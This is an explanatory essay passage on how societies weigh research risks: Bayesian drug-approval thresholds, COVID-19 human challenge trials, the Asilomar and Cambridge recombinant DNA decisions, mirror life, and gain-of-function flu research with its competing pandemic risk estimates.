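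They rate the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data on deaths and disability from 2010. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07, which they apply to every drug for simplicity. On this scale, failing to approve a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, failing to approve a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

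Researchers reduce a trial's results to a single score, which averages 0 for a useless drug. In the pancreatic cancer trial, a drug with the benefit that Montazerhodjat and Lo assume would average 2.83. If half of all candidate drugs work, and approving a useless drug is as bad as rejecting a good one, the best pass mark is halfway between these averages, at 1.42. If rejecting a good drug is worse, the pass mark falls by the natural logarithm of how many times worse it is, divided by 2.83. If it is ten times worse, the pass mark falls by about 0.8, to about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would reach 0.6 by luck in about 28% of trials, and a good drug would reach it in almost 99%.

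The working paper gives these results, among others:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

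The 2019 version gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA is too strict about drugs for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about drugs for some milder ones.

The threshold for HIV comes out close to the usual 2.5%, but it depends on a severity score that reflects the treatments available at the time. By 2010, effective drugs had turned HIV into a disease that many people lived with for decades. The same method would have given a much more permissive threshold in 1988, when patients had only AZT, so the result doesn't count against the protesters.

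The thresholds depend heavily on how likely a candidate drug is to work. If that chance were 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. If few candidates worked, the threshold would have to be much stricter. Even at 50%, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the proposed rule would be useless, compared with less than 3% under a conventional rule. The model does not account for the possibility that doctors might then trust approval less and companies might have less reason to look for drugs that clearly work.

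The method adds up harms across patients, and contractualists object to this when some people lose so that others can gain. The objection has little force here, because everyone with pancreatic cancer faces the same gamble beforehand and most would probably accept it. Someone still has to judge how bad each error is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest giving this task to a board of patients' representatives, perhaps with doctors, companies and others, but they would leave the final decision to the FDA.

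Drug companies already use Bayesian statistics for narrower purposes, such as finding a dose or bringing in evidence from outside a trial. The FDA issued draft guidance on these methods in 2026. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the guidance gives companies more flexibility but requires them to do more to evaluate a trial's design in advance.

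### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine sooner

AIDS patients who took unproven drugs hoped the drugs would help them, whereas healthy people who let researchers infect them take a risk mainly for other people's benefit. The justification for exposing healthy volunteers to that risk therefore depends more on their consent.

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people, giving a placebo to thousands more, and waiting to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose every volunteer to the disease, so they need far fewer people and get an answer within weeks. They have used such trials for influenza, malaria, typhoid and cholera.

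In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. Researchers would first find a dose that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give about 100 healthy volunteers, aged 20 to 45, either a vaccine or a placebo and expose them all to the virus. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people would receive it in an ordinary safety study, without deliberate exposure. Eyal and colleagues thought this could save several months. One model at the time predicted 20 million deaths that year, even with measures to slow the virus.

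Eyal and colleagues compared the volunteers to firefighters and to people who give a kidney to a relative, whom society allows to accept serious risks for others. They also argued that the extra risk would be small, because many volunteers would catch the virus anyway. As a hypothetical example, suppose that infection kills 1 in 10,000 healthy young adults, and that better care during the trial would halve that risk. A volunteer with a 40% chance of catching the virus outside the trial would raise her risk of death from 0.4 to 0.5 in 10,000 by joining. If her chance of catching it outside were 60%, joining would make her slightly safer. For this reason, Eyal and colleagues wanted volunteers from places where the virus was spreading fast.

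This argument treats the risk of infection outside the trial as fixed. People may face a high risk because they live in crowded housing or cannot work from home, and a government that could protect them should not treat their exposure as a reason to infect them. The risk outside the trial also falls once a vaccine exists, because someone who stays out may be vaccinated before she catches the virus.

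Eyal and colleagues did not think consent was enough. They accepted that medical trials may have an upper limit on risk, even when the volunteers are willing and the benefit to society is very large. One reason for a limit is that volunteers can misjudge a danger that even the researchers do not fully understand. Another is that the researchers would be causing the harm, so they need their own justification.

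*Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, 2021) describes eight conditions that a World Health Organization (WHO) working group set for these trials. Informed consent is one of them. Researchers must also have a scientific justification, weigh the risks against the benefits, consult the public, coordinate with other research teams, choose suitable sites, choose suitable participants, and submit the plan to expert review.

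### No reliable treatment and no long-term record

Researchers have studied typhoid for decades, and doctors can give antibiotics to a volunteer who has it. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* points out that COVID-19 was a new disease with no comparable treatment in 2020. Choosing young volunteers made death unlikely, but doctors had no dependable way to save someone who became seriously ill.

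Nobody knew the infection's long-term effects either, so even a volunteer who understood everything the researchers knew could not tell what it might do to her years later. She could still consent knowing that the risk was unknown, as test pilots do. But a committee would find it hard to apply an upper limit on risk without knowing how large the risk was.

Another objection, made by Evans (2020) in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, was that the chance of a faster vaccine does not justify the risk to volunteers without some expectation that the vaccine will be developed and reach people. If a trial succeeds but nobody makes or distributes the vaccine, the volunteers have taken the risk for very little.

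### The British trial

In March 2021, at the Royal Free Hospital in London, researchers dripped the COVID-19 virus into the noses of Jacob Hopkins, Alastair Fraser-Urquhart and other volunteers (Rosenheck, 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*). Imperial College London led the trial, which was the world's first COVID-19 challenge trial, and a specialist ethics committee reviewed it beforehand.

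*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann, Kalinova and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results of the trial, which involved 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. Everyone received the same low dose of virus, with no placebo group, because the aim was to learn how infection develops. No one received a vaccine. In Eyal and colleagues' plan, this preparation had to come before any vaccine test.

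The researchers screened volunteers' hearts, lungs and blood for signs that COVID-19 might be especially dangerous to them, and gave six of the first volunteers the antiviral remdesivir before they could become ill. Everyone stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days and could go home only after their swabs had shown no detectable virus for two days in a row, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. The researchers followed the volunteers for about a year and tested their memory and cognition. Such tests can reveal delayed harm, but only after volunteers have decided to take part.

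Two volunteers turned out to have developed antibodies before the researchers exposed them, so the analysis covered the other 34. Of these, 18 became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell or found it distorted, and none became seriously ill. With so few volunteers, the result is weak evidence about rare harms. Even if infection seriously harmed 1 in 100 people like them, there would be an 83% chance that none of the 18 would be seriously harmed.

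### Whether the trial saved time

Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, three months before the trial began. Deliberate infection therefore did not speed up the first vaccines, which companies had tested in ordinary trials with tens of thousands of people.

The delay came mostly from preparation. Christopher Chiu, the trial's leader, says in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* that the government commissioned the work in early 2020, roughly a year before the first infection. Researchers had to choose and manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find somewhere to contain it.

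Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, had assumed 30 to 120 days for this preparation. They simulated trials that started on 1 August 2020 and tested a 50% effective vaccine. A traditional trial would have led to a licence in November 2021. An adaptive trial, in which researchers check the results at intervals and can stop early, would have led to one between April and June that year, and a challenge trial between March and June. In the best case, with 30 days of preparation, the challenge trial saved one month over the adaptive one and prevented about 8,000 American deaths.

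The real trials produced results before all of these dates. The vaccines were much more effective than 50%, and infections rose steeply that autumn, so differences between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared quickly. Challenge trials save the most time when a disease is spreading slowly and an ordinary trial would have to wait for infections, but that is also when fewer people are dying each month.

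A challenge trial might still save time. A country that kept facilities and procedures ready might start one within weeks of an outbreak, although it would need a strain of the new virus. The 2020 argument was weaker than it looked because it relied on a trial probably saving months, which depended on a preparation time nobody had tested. Eyal later argued, with Gerhard and Strom in *Pandemic vaccine testing* (2022), for combining challenge trials with conventional ones.

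The British volunteers' infections still provided useful evidence of how quickly the virus multiplies. Modelling based on them suggested that rapid tests twice a week could identify infected people before they had produced 70% to 80% of their live virus. But this benefit is smaller than saving thousands of lives, and a committee that expected only this might have set a lower limit on the risk.

Testing vaccines by this method has also become harder. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports a second British trial, in which researchers exposed 36 people who already had some immunity, and none developed a sustained infection. If nobody in the placebo group becomes infected, researchers cannot tell whether a vaccine works.

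### When other people could be harmed

The British volunteers agreed to the risk of infection, and their consent was sufficient because quarantine kept that risk from reaching anyone else. If an infected volunteer had gone home early on a crowded train, the other passengers would have faced the risk without agreeing to it. Eyal and colleagues saw this problem in some HIV studies, where participants who stop their treatment may infect their partners, and proposed isolation to avoid it.

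Even when isolation keeps volunteers from infecting anyone, a trial can shift some of its risk to people outside it. Eyal and colleagues also promised sick volunteers priority for scarce life-saving equipment. In a full hospital, giving a volunteer a ventilator would leave another patient without one. The chance of this was tiny with 36 healthy young volunteers.

A limit on each person's risk is also inadequate when enough people share the risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be acceptable for each of 36 volunteers, because all of them will very likely survive. The same chance for each of eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, so a limit for bystanders would have to account for that total as well.

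Independent review is still possible when research puts bystanders at risk, and it matters more because bystanders have no chance to ask questions or refuse. But reviewers would need different expertise, since a committee that can judge a consent form may know little about how a virus escapes from a building. They would also need different authority. An ethics committee can forbid a trial that is too dangerous for its volunteers, and otherwise it lets each volunteer decide, but it has no mandate to accept a risk on behalf of the people who live nearby.

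## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: scientists, then a city, decide

In 1974 scientists voluntarily paused some research on recombinant DNA, which they make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to protect people who lived nearby.

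Researchers cut DNA with enzymes that leave sticky ends, so a piece from a frog will join a piece from a bacterium. They then put the combined DNA into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which copies it each time it divides. By 1974 they had done this with DNA from frogs and fruit flies.

Doctors hoped that bacteria carrying a human gene could make the human protein cheaply and in large amounts. Insulin was an obvious candidate because people with diabetes depended on insulin from pigs and cattle.

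### The scientists' pause

In June 1971 Bob Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to ask why Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists worried that it might cause cancer in people. According to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), Berg dismissed the concern at first but dropped the experiment a few months later.

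By 1974 several groups were planning similar work, and Berg was leading a committee of the National Academy of Sciences on its dangers. That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so the committee feared that altered strains might spread among people and perhaps cause cancer. It advised caution with experiments on other animal DNA but did not ask scientists to halt them.

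The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. Many scientists protested. But everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

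### Asilomar's scale of precautions

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four colleagues published that year, describes four levels:

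| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the dangers and expect very little harm | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Creates a new kind of organism that is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
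| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, microbes that have passed rigorous tests of confinement |

The participants relied most on using bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory, which would make a leak matter much less. They expected these strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". They also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

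This system let them act despite deep uncertainty. They expected their risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted stricter precautions at the start, to be loosened or tightened as evidence came in. But if they underestimated a risk early on, the precautions would be too weak, and researchers might find out only after something had escaped.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on Asilomar. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure. They bound scientists who received NIH money but not private companies.

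### Cambridge stops the work

In February 1976, Harvard used the classified advertisements of a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about its plan to build a P3 laboratory (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Harvard wrote that it wanted to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also represented industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces. He suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work.

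The public hearings opened on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. Others asked the scientists whether there was "zero risk". According to Cambridge Day, a local news site, answers in terms of probability were poorly received.

In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, using the public health power that allowed cities to stop nuisances and causes of sickness. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who criticised the research, reported in its *Current Opinion* that the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, though some later accounts describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work.

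Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had tried to play down the local danger by saying that people came to Harvard from all over, so "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". His remark shows the limits of a city's authority. A council elected by the people of Cambridge has a better claim than Harvard to accept a risk on their behalf, but not on behalf of the people of Boston, across the river. It also can't protect its own residents from a laboratory in another town.

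### A jury of residents

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two ways of choosing its members. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He rejected a board of experts because scientists were divided and it would be hard to find any who had not already made up their minds. He also worried about scientists with "a self interest in experimentation" controlling it.

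Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, an infectious disease doctor, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later became chairman. None did research in biology. Sullivan wanted people who could be unbiased, although Scheffler describes one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, as aligned with Science for the People. Modern citizens' assemblies often draw their members by lot, so no single official chooses them.

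The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Members wanted the scientists to prove that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Cambridge Day writes that supporters of the research had the more polished arguments, which is a reason for some caution about juries, but also that the existing data favoured them.

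In January 1977 the council received the board's unanimous recommendation to allow the work at P3 with extra precautions. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the most important precaution was probably a requirement to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* in all P3 experiments. Hayes said this added safety "at not much trouble to the researcher". George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board for educating itself. Meselson, however, thought the rules were strict enough for P4 experiments.

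Vellucci still tried to ban the research. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals on 7 February (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines law for everyone in the city, including companies. Institutions had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped bacteria and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside member, and a new city committee would review every proposed experiment. Anyone who broke the rules could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 with the weakened bacteria.

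### What the delays cost

The scientists' pause and the Cambridge moratorium each lasted about seven months. The city council extended the moratorium first by three months and then by 30 days. This probably did little to delay Harvard's work. A dean said in January 1977 that the university's new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, and the laboratory was still about to open in October 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978). The moratorium delayed MIT more, since some of its P3 laboratories were ready to use.

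Researchers at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre, both in California, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982. The Cambridge moratorium did not apply to them, and the 1974 letter had not asked scientists to stop work with ordinary animal genes. Even if the pause had delayed every later step by its full seven months, it would have moved the insulin's arrival from early 1982 to that autumn. Patients already had insulin from animals, so few would have died because of the delay.

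The rules adopted after Asilomar may have delayed research more than the pause did. They allowed scientists to put mammalian DNA only into weakened microbes, which were still being developed. Nobody knows which other treatments this delayed, or for how long.

Local regulation did not drive the industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's ordinance, then the strictest of its kind in the country, helped attract and keep biotechnology companies. According to Scheffler, companies needed buildings, loans and permits, and clear rules made it less likely that a public outcry would stop them after they had spent the money. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. The ordinance can't explain all of this, because Harvard and MIT were also there.

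### What a safe outcome proves

Fifty years later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA, in the city or anywhere else. That could mean the precautions worked, the research was never very dangerous, or people were lucky.

One accident suggests the danger was small. In 1982 a technician at the Cambridge laboratory of Biogen, a biotechnology company, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president went to sample the sewers himself, and Biogen told the public that the bacteria were "not a dangerous organism". If even small leaks of such bacteria could start epidemics, one would probably have happened in five decades of research.

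But the council had to decide in 1977, without decades of evidence. Suppose it had thought the research equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of a serious epidemic. If it then allowed the work and no epidemic followed, the probability that the research was harmless would rise only from 50% to about 53%. Even if the danger was real, a reckless decision would have looked safe nine times out of ten. Fifty years without an epidemic are much stronger evidence, because if the chance had been 10% every year, such a clean record would have had a probability of only about 0.5%. But that record is weak evidence about research that starts with a dangerous microbe, such as later experiments to make flu viruses more transmissible.

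Given what people knew at the time, the 1974 pause was easy to defend. It delayed research by months and anyone could end it, while an epidemic might have been impossible to reverse. The committee could explain how harm might happen, and it asked for a meeting within months to reconsider the pause. Its explanation gave it an answer to critics, who could object that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology and that a society that stopped for every imagined catastrophe would have no new medicines.

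The decision to resume was harder to defend. The scientists at Asilomar admitted that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help them survive. They were relying partly on weakened strains that did not exist yet, although they required tests of those strains before anyone relied on them. A good outcome could not show that the scientists had the right to decide, just as the surgeon's skill in *Mohr v. Williams* did not give him the right to operate on the ear his patient had not agreed to have treated.

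### Scientists as judges of their own work

The people at Asilomar discussed how to prevent laboratory accidents. They did not decide whether anyone should be able to redesign living things, or what governments might do with the technique. Berg had faced those questions in 1971, when he described his plans to students at a summer school in Sicily. According to a 1978 history that Cobb quotes, they argued about ethics until midnight, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards.

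Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science and society have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. Critics such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut object that the scientists defined the problem as a technical risk they could manage, and so decided which questions counted before the public could ask its own. The Boston chapter of Science for the People had nobody at the conference, but it sent an open letter at the time making a similar complaint, that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

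Weapons were another omission. Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar, and Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in its early years, says the debate "completely ignored" deliberate misuse because almost everyone was worrying about accidents. This matters for policy because containment measures such as airlocks can't stop someone who intends to release an organism.

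The Cambridge board left some of these gaps. It said that decisions about risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment", but it considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its task. Sullivan had asked it only about public health. Even a wider range of people can be limited to a narrow question if an official sets it.

Defenders of Asilomar reply that only molecular biologists understood the hazard well enough to act, and that they did stop their experiments. The second point is hard to dismiss, because scientists noticed the danger before any regulator did and paused work that could have made their careers. The risk to their careers made their warning especially believable, but they stood to gain from resuming the work, so their later assurances deserved more scrutiny.

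The Asilomar participants also acknowledged that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive and spread outside the laboratory, and asked for help from scientists who did. Molecular biologists were the right people to explain what the new techniques could do, but other specialists knew more about infection, and neither group had a mandate from the people of Cambridge.

### Asilomar's successors and mirror bacteria

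Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth anniversary meeting. This time the agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells, and social scientists and ethicists took part. These changes addressed some of the criticism of the first conference's subjects and participants. The meeting produced recommendations but no single set of rules like the one from 1975, and it had no more authority than the first conference to bind the public.

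One of the subjects was mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. In all known organisms, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and so might the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

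In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence that it would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once seen creating it as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning and thought the ability to make mirror life was "at least a decade away".

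Berg's committee held up experiments that laboratories were about to do, whereas the mirror-life group wants to prevent something that nobody can do yet, so patients lose little for now. The group's request also leaves researchers free to develop drugs from single mirror molecules, because these can't reproduce. They could make useful medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly and they may not provoke an immune reaction.

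The case for stopping is still uncertain. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might help it hide from the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from October 2026. Nobody can settle this by making one, because that is the experiment the scientists want to prevent.

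By October 2026 the call had gained support but had not led to a binding international ban. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned that mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem. The Straits Times article still called for global rules and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

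Any ban would also have to define where permitted research ends. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, a Ukrainian news report, describes mirror ribosomes as a direct step towards a complete organism. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so mirror versions might also help chemists make mirror drugs. The report says that US government documents now mention "mirror organisms", and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss a ban when they met in September. It describes an agreement between the two countries as still possible.

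## Experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible: weighing a pandemic against vaccines

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than 60% of those it infected, according to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*. The true death rate may have been lower, because doctors could have missed mild cases.

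Both teams wanted to find genetic changes that make bird flu more contagious in mammals, so that health authorities could watch for them in nature. But if an altered virus escaped, it might start the kind of pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. Unlike the volunteers in Britain's COVID-19 trial, most of the people at risk would never have heard of the research.

Scientists call this work gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is safe. The dispute is about the small part that could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

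### From a researchers' pause to a federal ban

The US government paid for both projects. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces them to a single award from the institute run by Anthony Fauci, who had backed early access to AIDS drugs in 1989. When the teams tried to publish, the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against it, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes. The board feared that the details would help someone make a weapon.

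In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. The board changed its advice in the meantime, and both papers came out in 2012. US officials then agreed to fund such work if it met seven conditions, listed in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Two of these were that the virus could also arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected that the flu researchers had ended the pause themselves, without hearing from governments, funders or international organisations.

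Three accidents at leading federal laboratories came to light in 2014. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes a shipment of live anthrax that should have been dead, forgotten vials of smallpox, and a culture of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That autumn the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

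The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposals itself. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes reports from January 2019 that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that sent more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the research, gave the policy an A minus in a report by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but complained that the public would learn little about the studies under review.

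That policy barely took effect. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might be dangerous and to write stricter rules. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without any new rules. The U.S. Government published them in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They ban federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by, among other things, making a microbe more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like those of 2011.

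An independent body will review research that might fall under the ban to make sure it doesn't. The policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research, and it says that stopping all of it would take a new law. Agencies must issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027, because one passage gives them 120 days and another gives them 180. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

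Much depends on that guidance. Lipsitch said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which research counts as dangerous. The NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines it first issued in 1976. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a single biosafety policy for all biohazards and invites comments until 19 October.

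### Two estimates, millions of times apart

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health specialist, estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a contagious new flu virus. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, cites both their estimate and Fouchier's much lower one. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation had three steps:

1. Infection. Workers in secure American laboratories had caught four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, so the chance of an infection was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
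2. Spread. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.01% to 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%.
3. Deaths. They thought a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

They concluded that each laboratory-year would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The upper figure is a 0.1% probability multiplied by 1.4 billion deaths. If the lower figure combines the lowest probability, 0.01%, with the lowest death toll, 2 million, it should be 200.

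Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year, 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure.

Almost all of this gap comes from how well each side expects a laboratory's safeguards to work. The comparison uses the same number of deaths for both, and the models of how an uncontrolled outbreak starts account for only a twelvefold difference, between 5% and 60%. To estimate the effect of safeguards, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier started from the precautions in his own laboratory, such as special equipment, experienced staff, vaccination and quarantine, and multiplied together the reductions in risk he expected from them.

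Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if a single mistake can defeat all three, and people make that mistake one time in 100,000, the risk is about 10,000 times higher. The contaminated flu culture of 2014 was a mistake of this kind, because people who believe they are handling a mild virus have no reason to take the precautions that H5N1 requires.

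Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure also has weaknesses. It rests on only four infections, which are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, and the average includes laboratories with weaker precautions than Fouchier's. Defenders of the research can also point to the wider American record. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 639 possible releases of dangerous microbes from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 led to infections, and none of the infected workers passed the infection on. But many of those microbes do not spread easily between people, so the record is weak evidence about a virus altered to spread.

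Even so, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate at least comes from counting events that happened, and the weaknesses in their figure could make it wrong by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred. Fouchier's figure holds only if safeguards almost never fail together, and no laboratory could have a record long enough to support a claim about 33 billion years.

### The government's own study

During the funding pause, the NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated that accidents in this research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The upper end of that nationwide range equals what Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for a single laboratory. Gryphon also estimated that ordinary flu viruses escaping from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80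 million people. Multiplying the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, though a virus made more contagious might kill more.

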